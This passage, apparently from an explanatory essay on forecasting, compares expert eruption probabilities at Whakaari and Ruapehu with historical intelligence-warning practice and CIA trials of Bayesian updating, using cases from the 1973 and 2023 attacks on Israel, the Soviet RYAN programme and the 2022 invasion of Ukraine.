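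The alert level can even fall while the danger is high. On 12 December 2019, three days after the fatal eruption at Whakaari, Kilgour's *Whakaari/White Island eruption* (2019) announced a reduction from level 3 to level 2 because no further eruption had followed. Tremor had become very strong overnight, and the panel put the probability of another eruption within 24 hours at 50–60%. According to Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019), GNS scientists had to stress that the lower level did not mean a lower risk.

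In practice the level and the forecast are still connected. The level describes present activity, but it also determines how often the panel revises its forecast. *Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks* adds that changes of level often reflect the group's view of how likely an eruption is.

### Whakaari before and after the eruption

Whakaari was at level 1 in late October 2019. Over the following weeks, signs of unrest included tremor, some ground deformation, raised sulphur dioxide emissions and geysering, according to SunLive's *UK volcanologist weighs in on Whakaari eruption*. GNS raised the level to 2 on 18 November, and the panel gave new estimates that day and on 2 December.

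On Monday 9 December the group met and voted on the alert level. It had drafted a bulletin but not sent it when the volcano erupted at 2.11 p.m. (1News, *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption*, 2023). Of the 47 people on the island, 22 died and 25 suffered serious injuries (Courts of New Zealand, 2025). GNS staff needed special permission to go within 520 metres of the vent, but in the minutes before the explosion a webcam showed tour groups near the edge of the crater. When Deligne and colleagues described the procedure in 2018, GNS used the results only for its own staff, not to advise tour operators.

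After the eruption, GNS published the panel's estimates in *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, starting with Miller (2019). The table shows the probability that an eruption affecting the area beyond the vent would occur within 24 hours.

| Date | Window the panel considered | Probability within 24 hours | State of the volcano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2019 | Probably 13 weeks | 0.1–0.2% | Alert level 1 |
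| 2 December | Probably 4 weeks | About 0.2–0.4% (inferred) | Alert level 2 |
| 9 December | | | Fatal eruption |
| 10 December | 24 hours | 35–50% | Weak seismic activity, steam and mud jets |
| 11 December | 24 hours | 40–60% | Tremor rising |
| 12 December | 24 hours | 50–60% | Tremor very high |
| 13 December | 24 hours | 50–60% | Tremor drops sharply in the evening |
| 14 December | 24 hours | 35–50% | Tremor much lower |
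| 15 December | 24 hours | 30–45% | Tremor low |
| 16 December | 24 hours | 30–40% | Tremor low |
| 17 December | 24 hours | 25–40% | Tremor low, open vent |
| 18 December | 24 hours | 20–40% | Tremor low |
| 19 December | 24 hours | 15–30% | Tremor low, strong gas flow |
| 23 December | 2 weeks | 2–10% | Tremor low, strong gas flow |
| 6 January 2020 | 4 weeks | 1–2% | No further eruption |
| 22 January | 4 weeks | 1% | Lava visible in the vents |

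The figure for 2 December comes from comparisons in later updates. On 14 December, Deligne (2019), in *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, described a probability of 35–50% as about 100 times the early December figure. That ratio is only approximate, because it was still given as "about 100 times" on 18 December, when the estimate had fallen to 20–40%. In January, Deligne (2020), in *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, described the new estimate of 1–2% as about five times the early December figure, which implies 0.2–0.4%. The updates also list the windows as four weeks for October and 13 weeks for December, which reverses the usual routine and is probably a mistake.

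On these figures, the panel had roughly doubled its estimate since October. A daily probability of 0.2–0.4% is a 5–11% chance over four weeks, and the eruption came after one week. The eruption alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. According to the Rotorua Daily Post, Gill Jolly of GNS later said in court that an accurate warning would have been impossible with current technology and knowledge. University of Auckland scientists disagreed in *Eruption alert system would have given 16 hours' warning at Whakaari* (2020), based on a machine-learned alert that they had tested on past data.

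GNS sent the new estimates to the police, who had to decide whether to recover the bodies still on the island. On 13 December eight members of the Defence Force landed there. In *White Island eruption*, Moodie (2019) quotes a colonel who put the chance of an eruption at 6% in any three hours, when scientists judged the 24-hour chance to be about 50%. Dividing 50% by the eight three-hour periods in a day gives about 6%, but division is accurate only for small probabilities, and the conversion formula gives 8.3%. If the 6% came from division, it understated the team's risk by about a quarter.

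### Nine days without a second eruption

The panel thought another eruption quite likely, but none occurred. GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island eruption* (2019) bulletin of 14 December mentions only a brief emission of ash that stayed within the vent area.

For six of the days, 11, 12 and 15–18 December, the midpoints of the ranges were 50%, 55%, 37.5%, 35%, 32.5% and 30%. They add up to 2.4, so the panel's figures implied an eruption on two or three of those six days. If the days were independent, the chance of none would be:

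**0.5 × 0.45 × 0.625 × 0.65 × 0.675 × 0.7 = 0.043, or about 4%**

Including 13, 14 and 19 December raises the expected number to 3.6 and lowers the chance of none to just under 1%. Even if the lowest value in every range was correct, the chance of nine quiet days was only about 2%.

As with the months of unrest at Campi Flegrei, the same few uncertainties applied throughout, so the days were not independent. On 19 December, GeoNet wrote in its *Whakaari/White Island eruption* (2019) bulletin that an explosion could still happen if unstable material collapsed around a vent or if the gas flow weakened and let water in. Two days earlier, GeoNet (2019) had explained that such events were hard to forecast, and that this continuing uncertainty helped keep the probability high even though the volcano had become quieter.

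Uncertainty shared across days can make a long quiet spell more likely than it would be if the days were independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that the vent is equally likely to be blocked or open on the first morning and stays that way. The chance of an eruption on any given day is 90% if the vent is blocked and 10% if it is open. The forecast for the first day is 50%, the same as the panel's midpoint. But the chance of nine quiet days is about 19%, because nine quiet days are fairly likely if the vent is open.

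In this example, though, the forecast would soon fall from near 50%, because one quiet day is strong evidence that the vent is open. The probability would be 18% on the second day and 11% on the third. The panel's midpoint was 55% on both of those days and still 30% on the eighth. The panel had good reason to keep its estimate high at first, because tremor was rising. On 13 December the tremor suddenly dropped, probably because steam and gas could now escape freely through an open vent, as GNS's Craig Miller told the reporter Jamie Morton. The panel then lowered its figures only gradually.

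Each day's estimate should already account for the quiet days before it. If it does, multiplying the daily chances of no eruption gives the correct chance of no eruption over the whole period, even when the same underlying cause affects the risk on each day. So the shared uncertainty doesn't justify the panel's figures, which were probably too high that week.

The nine estimates are limited evidence of how well the panel forecasts in general, because a single misjudgement, perhaps about how easily the vent could become blocked, could have made them all too high. They are closer to one poor forecast than to nine. A week before the fatal eruption, the same panel had put the probability at less than half a percent a day. Some of the overestimate in December may also have been deliberate, if GNS was still using the 84th percentile.

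The change of window may also have affected the answers. On 19 December the panel gave a 15–30% probability of an eruption in the next day. Four days later its estimate for the next two weeks was equivalent to 2–10% a day, as The Watchers' *Very hot gas and steam emissions continue at White Island volcano* (2019) reported, although tremor was still low and the gas flow still strong. That is about 25–77% over the two weeks, whereas 15–30% a day would have given 90–99%. In January the panel's estimate for *four* weeks was equivalent to about 25–43%. The experts may have had a general sense that an eruption was quite possible and given similar numbers for very different windows. This is only a possibility, because two more quiet weeks were also a reason to lower the January estimate.

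The verbal labels also added some confusion. On 15 December, GeoNet (2019) called a probability of 30–45% a "medium likelihood", but in the next day's update Deligne called 30–40% "unlikely".

### The panel and the network at Ruapehu

Ruapehu is a volcano with a hot crater lake and three ski areas, which receive up to 10,000 visitors a day in winter. The monitoring group has regularly estimated the probability of an eruption there since 2014. After the pilot for Whakaari, GNS built a Bayesian network for Ruapehu that recalculates the probability every day. The researchers then ran it on past data and compared the results with the group's estimates.

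Records of the lake's temperature and some of its chemistry go back far enough for the network to learn how they relate to eruptions. Records of most other signals cover at most one eruption. The data could show how often those signals appear without an eruption, but experts had to estimate how often they would appear with one. Experts alone estimated some other probabilities, including those for hidden processes.

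Changes in the instruments limited the data further. Detection had improved so much that the researchers dropped all earthquake records from before 2015. Setting a minimum magnitude, as at Taupō, would have let them keep the older records, but it would have excluded small earthquakes, which can be a warning, as they were before Tongariro erupted in 2012. Tremor data were easier to adjust. One seismic station closed in 2017, but its replacement had run alongside it for four years, so the researchers could convert the old readings to the new station's scale.

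They examined three periods of unrest, none of which ended in an eruption.

| Period | Notable signals | Network's probability over 91 days | Panel's estimate (84th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2016 | Lake at 46.3°C, its hottest since the 1995–96 eruptions | Rose from 5% to 23%, peaked at 30% | Rose on 11 May, returned to 9% on 5 July |
| September–December 2018 | Lake temperature swinging between 28 and 33°C; a burst of high tremor | 10–45% | About 8% |
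| December 2020–January 2021 | Highest carbon dioxide flux since measurements began in 2003 | About 12% | 30% |

In May 2016 the network's probability rose eight to ten days before the panel's. It stayed high for about 40 days, with some dips, while the panel's stayed high for 56. The study attributes the lag to the panel's fixed four-week interval. That can explain why the panel's probability fell late, but not why it rose late, because the volcano was still at level 1 when the network's probability rose. Any member of the team could have asked for a new estimate during those eight to ten days, but the panel gave one only when the group raised the alert level. The panel also switched from a 91-day to a 28-day window then, so its daily probability increased by more than its raw figures did.

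The researchers suggest that the panel may also have suffered from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number, in this case the long-term eruption rate. That would fit late 2018, when the panel's estimate barely changed. The network's estimate changed so much because the network sorts readings into two or three bands, and a lake temperature above about 31°C counts as high. That autumn the temperature kept crossing this threshold, and the probability rose and fell with it. The group had seen the same fluctuations and did not consider them unusual enough to raise the alert level. There was no eruption in any of the three periods, so it is impossible to tell whether the network's quicker response was also more accurate.

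The network may also have had an unfair advantage. Scientists measure gas from the air only about every six weeks and sample the lake about once a month, so the researchers interpolated values for the days between. In a test on past data, the value for a day between two flights depends partly on the later flight, which would not yet have happened if the network were running live.

In December 2020 the panel reacted more strongly than the network. The network did not respond to the record gas flux, and its probability rose only when the lake temperature peaked five days later. The network treats all readings in the top band alike, even a record. The study finds that the panel's 30% agrees well with the upper end of the network's range. However, the alert level was 2, for which the panel's usual window is 28 days. If the panel used that window, its 30% is equivalent to about 69% over 91 days,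 far above the network's 12%.

The researchers also compared long-term rates. From the forecasts for 2014 to 2022 they calculated how many eruptions a year each method implied.

| Source | Eruptions per year |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.21 (range 0.09–0.46) |
| Panel | 0.17 (range 0.05–0.35) |
| Eruption record since 1950 | 0.28 |
| Eruption record since 2000 | 0.05 |

Both methods' estimates fall between the two historical rates, which the researchers find intuitively reasonable. The lower historical rate, the one since 2000, rests on a single eruption in 2007. No eruption of the relevant size happened in the eight years of the comparison. The chance of that is about 18% at the network's rate, 26% at the panel's, 11% at the rate since 1950 and 67% at the rate since 2000. The quiet years are slight evidence for the lower rates, but not enough to tell whether the network or the panel was better.

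### Schedules and triggers

On a schedule, experts reconsider their estimates even when nobody has noticed a change, and no estimate stays in use after its window has ended. An estimate can still be weeks out of date before the next round. Triggers can close that gap, but the New Zealand group's main trigger is a change of alert level, and at Whakaari in 2016 the level changed only after an eruption or ash venting had begun. Montserrat's rule that a probability lapses at the next significant event has the same limitation. Letting any member call a round is more flexible, but someone has to decide that a signal is unusual enough, and that person's own estimate may be out of date.

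The Ruapehu study suggests asking the panel for new estimates when the network's probability rises. In late 2018 that probability peaked four times in three months, which could have led to four extra rounds, none of them followed by an eruption. That many false alarms would be hard to defend as grounds for closing ski areas, but emailing a team of scientists takes little effort. The threshold for asking the panel again can therefore be much lower than the threshold for action such as closures.

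A trigger can also depend on the wrong signal. More than half of Ruapehu's eruptions have followed lake temperatures above 40°C, but in September 2007 it erupted through a lake colder than 13°C and severely injured a climber. A panel that met only when the lake was hot would have had no reason to meet before that eruption.

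## Indicator lists in intelligence warning

Deciding what to watch is also the first task in intelligence warning, where analysts list the steps an adversary might take before an attack. American analysts began drawing up such lists in the late 1940s, during early Cold War crises such as the Berlin blockade. North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks, as Grabo recounts in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), a committee from several agencies was meeting regularly to judge whether an attack was coming. Grabo worked for this Watch Committee throughout its 25 years.

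### How a warning staff works

The staff begins by working out what an adversary must do before attacking, and what else it may do. An army has to supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and give the order to attack. The government may also prepare the public for war, or redirect the economy if it expects a long war. Grabo lists three sources for the details: logic and long precedent, the country's military doctrine, and its behaviour in a recent war or crisis. After the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, analysts refined their lists using the preparations they had observed.

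One American list from the 1960s had 123 indicators. Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* gives examples such as bombers moving to forward bases, new military codes, and Soviet scientists cancelling visits abroad.

Analysts once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but Grabo says these categories proved misleading. Some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, but in 1956 the Soviet Union made all its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in a few days.

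Even a major crisis involves only a fraction of the steps on a long indicator list, and collectors observe only a fraction of those. The absence of most indications is therefore weak evidence that no attack is coming. Grabo would keep an indicator on the list even if collectors are unlikely to observe it, because they may learn of it by luck.

The list is also supposed to direct collection, so that agents and observers abroad know what to look for, but Grabo admits that it often stays in the safe. When something happens, collectors need to know exactly what to look for in their own area and need relief from routine requests. She expected short lists written for a particular city or region to be more useful.

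Analysts then enter each indication in a chronology, under the date it happened rather than the date they heard about it. They include rumours, marked as such, and actions by their own side that might have provoked a response. A chronology can reveal connections between events that different specialists are following. In 1962, one group of American analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin while another studied Latin America. In September the Soviet Union announced that it had raised the readiness of its forces. Analysts realised only later that the announcement had probably coincided with the arrival of the first strategic missiles in Cuba.

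Finally, as Grabo argues, analysts have to judge what the indications mean in combination. She writes that merely ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". The formula used at Campi Flegrei, by contrast, adds up weighted anomalies. Grabo also distrusted consensus, because in her experience a minority within each agency had often made the best judgement in a crisis. That may be partly hindsight, since people remember a lone analyst who was right more readily than one who was wrong.

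Grabo adds that a warning does not exist until an official has received it and knows it is a warning. In Korea, American forces first detected Chinese troops around 26 October 1950. On 15 November an intelligence committee gave substantial warning that China would probably intervene on a large scale. Nobody ordered the advancing troops to stop or prepare defences, and China launched a massive offensive on 26 November.

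### Capability and intention

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should judge what an enemy can do rather than what it intends to do. This makes sense for field commanders, who have to be ready for anything the enemy could attempt. Commanders broke the rule during the advance in Korea when they discounted China's ability to intervene because they assumed it did not intend to.

Grabo thinks the rule is too narrow for national governments, which need to know what is likely to happen. She also disputes that capability is easier to judge than intention. In 1950 the number of Chinese troops moving into Manchuria was probably at least double most estimates. Capability is also evidence of intention, because states rarely build up large forces without expecting to use them. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could see an enormous Allied force gathering in Britain, and they had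 little reason to doubt that it would invade.

A state may also build up its forces to frighten an opponent into concessions. In October 1962 the United States was likely to attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but did not need to, because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Grabo argues that the intention to attack was still real. That is reasonable, but a forecast of an attack has to account for both the chance that threats fail and the chance that the state then uses force. If threats are 50% likely to fail, and the state is 80% likely to use force when they do, the probability of an attack is 40%.

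### Why the judgement should not wait

*Tactical warning* comes when an attack has begun or is too close for the attacker to call off. *Strategic warning* comes early enough for a government to respond, sometimes months ahead.

Grabo argues in *Strategic Warning* that the evidence often gets thinner as an attack approaches. The most visible preparations, such as moving divisions and stockpiling supplies, may be finished weeks before the attack. The remaining steps are mostly staff meetings, issuing ammunition and giving the final order, which are much easier to hide. A US national estimate of 1966, by contrast, said that intelligence would probably give warning of a Soviet attack only in the last few hours, if at all.

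In 1968 the forces that would invade Czechoslovakia were largely in place by 1 August, and American agencies were giving their firmest assessments of the danger. After Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders reached a shaky political agreement, the agencies began to emphasize the threat less, although more troops were still moving into Poland. The invasion began on the night of 20 August. Grabo thinks the agencies had put off judging whether the Soviet Union *would* invade because they expected clearer evidence if an invasion was imminent.

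Forecasting the date of an attack is harder still. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned attack dates, in which about 51% of the attacks went ahead on schedule, 44% were late and 5% were early. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack on Western Europe 29 times before May 1940. A German officer, Hans Oster, told the Dutch about nearly every planned date, including the final one. By then so many dates had passed without an attack that the Dutch did not put their forces on alert.

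Grabo therefore ranks the questions by how reliably analysts can answer them: first whether the adversary is preparing to attack, then whether its preparations are complete and when they will be, and last when it will attack.

Readers can lose confidence in an early warning with no end date if the event does not come soon. Starting in October 1969, the Watch Committee's reports forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight weeks in a row. The committee then dropped the forecast because its readers had begun to doubt the repeated warnings, although it still believed the offensive was coming. It renewed the forecast in January, and the offensive came in mid-February. A probability that the offensive would begin within the next six months would have expressed the same uncertainty about timing and shown readers that eight quiet weeks did not prove the forecast wrong.

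### Which indicators separate the explanations?

Troops moving to a border may be preparing to invade, taking part in an exercise or putting pressure on a neighbour. The table below uses invented ratings to show how likely five indicators would be under each explanation.

| Indicator | Routine exercise | Threat to win concessions | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops move to the border | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely |
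| Reservists report for duty | Could appear | Likely | Highly likely |
| Diplomats' families leave | Highly unlikely | Could appear | Likely |
| Field hospitals receive blood supplies | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Troops go home on schedule | Highly likely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely |

The first indicator has no diagnostic value among these three explanations because it is equally likely under each. Blood supplies are much more informative, as is a scheduled return to barracks, which is evidence against an invasion.

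Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles written for the CIA on this kind of reasoning. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer advises analysts to list the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then find the evidence that best distinguishes between the hypotheses. Heuer also warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. If the true explanation is not among the hypotheses listed, filling in the rest of the matrix will not reveal it.

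The Indicators Validator, a technique promoted by Heuer's later collaborator Randolph Pherson, applies the same idea to future events. In the version described in Pherson Associates' training slides, *Indicators* (2012), analysts list mutually exclusive scenarios and think of indicators for each. They rate how likely each indicator is under every scenario, on the five-point scale used in the table. They then move the most diagnostic indicators to the top and drop those with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings.

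In the invented table, this rule would remove troop movements. It would probably remove the call-up of reservists too, although that is somewhat more likely before an invasion than before an exercise. Dropping troop movements would also be a mistake if the analysts had forgotten a fourth scenario, in which nothing unusual is happening, because troop movements distinguish that scenario from the other three. A staff may therefore need one set of indicators to notice a crisis and another to judge where it is heading.

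The ratings also leave the strength of the evidence vague. If "likely" means 70% and "unlikely" means 20%, blood supplies are 3.5 times as probable before an invasion as before a mere threat. If "unlikely" means 5%, they are 14 times as probable.

Ramsey and Boerner had already tried scoring indicators against hypotheses in the 1960s. Five people experienced in warning work scored 28 indicators against seven hypotheses, including a surprise attack, a limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The scale ran from −2 (strong evidence against the hypothesis) to +2 (strong evidence for it). The judges agreed closely on many indicators but hardly at all on others. When they explained their scores, some of the disagreement turned out to come from different ideas of what the hypotheses meant, as it had with "high" signals at Whakaari.

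The researchers then compared the average scores for eight of the indicators. The patterns for limited war and guerrilla war were very similar, so those indicators were little use for telling the two apart. Surprise attack had a distinct pattern. Ramsey and Boerner found the results encouraging because they matched what analysts already believed, but analysts had supplied the scores, so a match was likely. The study did not test the scores against real crises.

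It also had judges score how far an indicator *supported* a hypothesis. A judge who thinks a surprise attack very unlikely may give every indicator of one a low score, even an indicator that would almost certainly appear before such an attack. Pherson instead asks how likely the indicator is if the scenario is true, which separates that judgement from how likely the scenario itself is.

### Israel in 1973: the wrong list, and an enemy that knew it

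Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli intelligence relied on an informal checklist known as "the Concept" (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). According to the checklist, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. Israel also expected Egypt to begin with a bombing campaign, so its head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, watched Egyptian airfields for signs of one.

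Egypt had judged that it would lose too many aircraft in such a campaign, and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. The Israelis were watching for preparations that Egypt did not need to make, and were reassured when they saw none.

Egypt also made its real preparations look normal. From the late 1960s it held a yearly exercise near the canal, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there. About a week before the war it called up reservists, supposedly for the exercise, and then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel had used a similar trick in 1967, when it sent several thousand soldiers on leave the weekend before its surprise attack on Egypt.

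The exercises made a build-up weaker evidence of an attack. In an invented example, if troops always gather at the canal before an attack but do so in only one in 20 autumns otherwise, a build-up has a likelihood ratio of 20. If they gather there every autumn, the ratio falls to 1. Israel had counted on at least 48 hours' warning to mobilise its reserves, but it ordered only a partial call-up on the morning of the attack.

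### RYAN: a list that produced its own alarm

In 1981 the Soviet Union began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The two main Soviet intelligence services, the KGB and the military's GRU, told officers in Western capitals to look for preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. The KGB's list of indicators for London included lights burning late in government buildings and the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain were not paid.

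Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as support for its fears and asked for more.

Lit office windows meant little unless somebody knew how many were lit on ordinary nights, since an office may also be lit because of a budget deadline or the cleaners. The reports were not independent either, since they were all written in response to the same request from people who expected an attack. Grabo too wanted analysts to presume that an adversary would try to surprise them. But she expected them to check worrying reports against other evidence and said that they should rarely, if ever, raise the alarm over a single one, whereas RYAN discouraged that kind of scepticism.

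In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on higher alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. Besides RYAN, very poor relations with the United States and the imminent arrival of new American missiles in Europe added to their fear.

### Israel in 2023: indications explained away

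On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had known for more than a year of a plan for such an attack, called Jericho Wall. Copple reports that officials had dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". According to later press reports, an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise closely resembled the plan, but a senior officer rejected the comparison.

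Officials thought the attack was beyond Hamas's abilities and would make no sense given how Israel would respond. Copple objects that they did not consider what Hamas might hope to gain, or that its idea of a rational choice might differ from theirs. In *Early Warning Revisited*, an article in an Israeli military journal, Shapira discusses earlier scholars who similarly argued that whether an attack comes as a surprise depends partly on how the victim interprets the world.

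Armed groups also train to keep up morale or impress supporters, so the exercise had a possible innocent explanation. But even if such an exercise were only three times as likely before an attack as at other times, it should still have tripled the odds of an attack. Analysts who dismiss each indication because it could be harmless will leave their estimate unchanged however many they receive.

### Ukraine in 2022: a warning that proved right

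American and British intelligence warned their governments about three months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Copple traces the warning in stages. Russia had openly stated its claims on Ukraine, then moved forces toward the border from its central and western military districts. By 19 February it was setting up field hospitals, which made an invasion look imminent.

The United States also published much of what it knew, including details of alleged Russian plans to stage a pretext for war. Some news reports based on American intelligence named 16 February as a possible date for the invasion. Russia did not invade that day, but American officials kept warning that it might, as Grabo would have advised.

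France and Germany, by contrast, were caught off guard because, according to Copple, they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. The difference therefore seems to have come at least partly from what each government thought Putin was willing to do.

American officials were right about Russia's intention but badly overestimated its capability, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days. This fits Grabo's argument that capability is not always easier to judge than intention. The correct judgement of intention is only one success, in a case where the build-up was exceptionally large and visible.

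### How an adversary differs from a volcano

Pherson Associates warn that an adversary can learn which indicators analysts are watching and adapt to them. Unlike a volcano, which may also give misleading signals, the adversary can then mislead analysts deliberately, and in several ways.

An adversary can hide its preparations, which makes an absence of signals harder to interpret. In the earlier invented example, the absence of earthquakes lowered the probability of an eruption from 5% to just under 3%. If an adversary concealed four out of five such signals, the chance of seeing one before an attack would fall from 50% to 10%, the same as when no attack is coming. Seeing no signal should then leave the probability at 5%. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Japanese fleet stopped using its radios. Edward Layton, an American naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, assumed that the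 aircraft carriers were still in home waters.

An adversary can also send reassuring signals. Ramsey and Boerner listed a sudden shift to softer propaganda as an indicator of general war, because it might be meant to make the United States relax. But an analyst who applies this reasoning too freely can treat both threats and friendly gestures as evidence of an attack. Ramsey and Boerner suggested grouping indicators by how easily the Soviet bloc could manipulate them. A speech is easy to fake, while moving several divisions is expensive and hard to conceal.

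Finally, an adversary can change its plans because someone has warned about them. According to Grabo, commanders have postponed attacks or brought them forward simply because they believed the enemy had learned the date. If Putin had called off the invasion because of the American warnings, the warnings would have worked, but many people would have concluded that they were wrong. A forecast doesn't affect whether a volcano erupts, so a quiet volcano is stronger evidence against an eruption forecast than an attack that never comes is against a warning.

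### Can better methods prevent surprise?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argues that intelligence failures are inevitable. He attributes the major ones mainly to leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. He adds that the evidence is usually ambiguous and that reforms made after a failure tend not to last. Remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate or always assuming the worst either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. For instance, a staff that always assumed the worst would constantly raise false alarms.

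Israel's experience supports this argument. Betts lists six reforms proposed there after the 1973 war, such as a central evaluation unit and more autonomy for non-military intelligence. The United States already had an equivalent of each, yet the war surprised it too. The Israeli commission of inquiry called for more room for dissenting opinions, but Copple sees the same institutional problems in the 2023 failure.

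Even if some failures are inevitable, their number can change. A collection of famous surprise attacks cannot show how often warning works, because attacks that a warning prevented attract little attention. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compares failures with successes and concludes that precise, tactical intelligence combined with leaders who are willing to listen matters more than imagination and better analysis. A reviewer for Air University Press found the argument convincing.

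Dahl emphasises tactical intelligence, while Grabo advises against counting on it. They may disagree partly because they have different threats in mind. An army has to mobilise, often in view of satellites, but a small terrorist group may make no large, visible preparations, so only a specific tip or intercepted message would reveal its plan.

They also disagree about what went wrong in past cases. Dahl thinks the United States lacked tactical intelligence before Pearl Harbor, while Copple thinks it had ample warning and its commanders were waiting for certainty. On 27 November 1941 the Navy warned of a sudden Japanese move "in any direction", but its analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on Malaya. This supports both Dahl's point that the warning was imprecise and Copple's view that the commanders had enough reason to take precautions.

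Copple proposes that militaries stop making plans that depend on unambiguous warning. Copple once watched officers argue for more than 90 minutes about what such a warning would look like, without reaching agreement. A plan could instead call for precautions once an adversary is ready to attack, even if its intention is still in doubt.

Acting earlier would mean more false alarms, which can make the next warning harder to believe. Betts notes that Israel's military command had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers who had doubted the danger. In October he was right but could not persuade them.

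## Attempts to make intelligence analysts update by Bayes' rule

If analysts had to give every report a likelihood ratio and calculate the new probability with Bayes' rule, they would find it harder to explain away indications one by one, as Israeli officials did before October 2023. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began testing this approach in 1967.

Experiments at the University of Michigan had suggested that people need help with the arithmetic. Jack Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes one in which students drew poker chips from a box without knowing whether 60% or 40% were red. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the box is mostly red by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds should be 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, but the students moved too little from even odds.

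In a second experiment, participants rated invented intelligence reports. When their own ratings implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave overall odds of 2 to 1. Zlotnick considers this too cautious. Such caution is clearly a mistake with poker chips, since each draw is independent, but some caution may be justified with intelligence reports, because several reports can have the same cause.

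### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence re-examined the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis. It compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would not, despite its growing military aid. The starting odds for January 1962 were ten to one against missiles. Zlotnick does not say how many people rated the evidence.

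They rated events rather than reports, so several reports of one event counted once. Each event received a likelihood ratio, L, and a reliability rating, r, between 0 and 1:

**odds after the event = odds before the event × L^r**

Evidence with a reliability rating of 1 gets its full weight, and evidence rated 0 gets none. Zlotnick gives two examples. Friction between Cuba's leaders and Moscow was 1.2 times as likely if missiles were not coming, and its reliability was 0.8. Hints that Cuba would gain new military power in September were 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming, and their reliability was 0.5. After weighting for reliability, the first multiplies the odds of missiles by 0.86 and the second by 1.22. Together they would change odds of 10 to 1 against missiles to about 9.4 to 1.

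With all the evidence included, the odds against missiles fell to 3 to 1 by mid-September. A real intelligence estimate at that time also judged missiles unlikely. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before American aircraft photographed the missile sites.

This is weak evidence for the method, because the people who chose the ratings in 1967 knew how the crisis had turned out. The result also depended heavily on the starting odds. If those had been 100 to 1 against missiles, the same evidence would still have left the odds at 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick recommended repeating the calculation with different ratings to see whether the conclusion changed.

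### Six analysts and a possible Sino-Soviet war

In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes an experiment that avoided hindsight by asking six senior analysts from six CIA offices about this threat while it was current. On 30 August they put the probability of an attack during September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Some of this spread may have come from ambiguity in the question, since Fisk describes the event variously as a major attack, an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capability, and a nuclear attack.

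Each week the analysts gave a direct estimate. They also listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, and the organisers merged these into a master list. For every event, each analyst estimated how likely it was to have really happened, and how likely it would be if an attack was coming and if one was not. A modified Bayes' rule turned these answers into a second probability, which became the starting point for the next week's calculation.

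The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than the direct estimate, so it proved more accurate. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, it had always been higher. But all six were forecasting the same event, and a method that lowered every probability regardless of the evidence would also have done well. Fisk also publishes none of the analysts' conditional probabilities, so readers cannot check which events most affected the results.

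Fisk values the method mainly as "a kind of accounting system" and does not claim that the experiment proved it better at forecasting. Before the experiment, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts and had no record to settle the argument. Their ratings showed exactly where they disagreed. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing in September, one analyst treated the visit as a strong sign against war and another as irrelevant.

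### Regular reports on the Middle East

In 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, told the agency to experiment with new methods of political analysis. According to *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (Heuer, 1978), the first major project used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of military attacks. Panels of analysts reported regularly on the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between the Soviet Union and China, and, from autumn 1974 to June 1976, a war between Israel and its neighbours.

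Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, explains the Middle East reports. The analysts considered four hypotheses about the next 30 days:

- Syria, Israel and Egypt plan no major hostilities.
- Syria plans to attack Israel, alone or with other Arab states.
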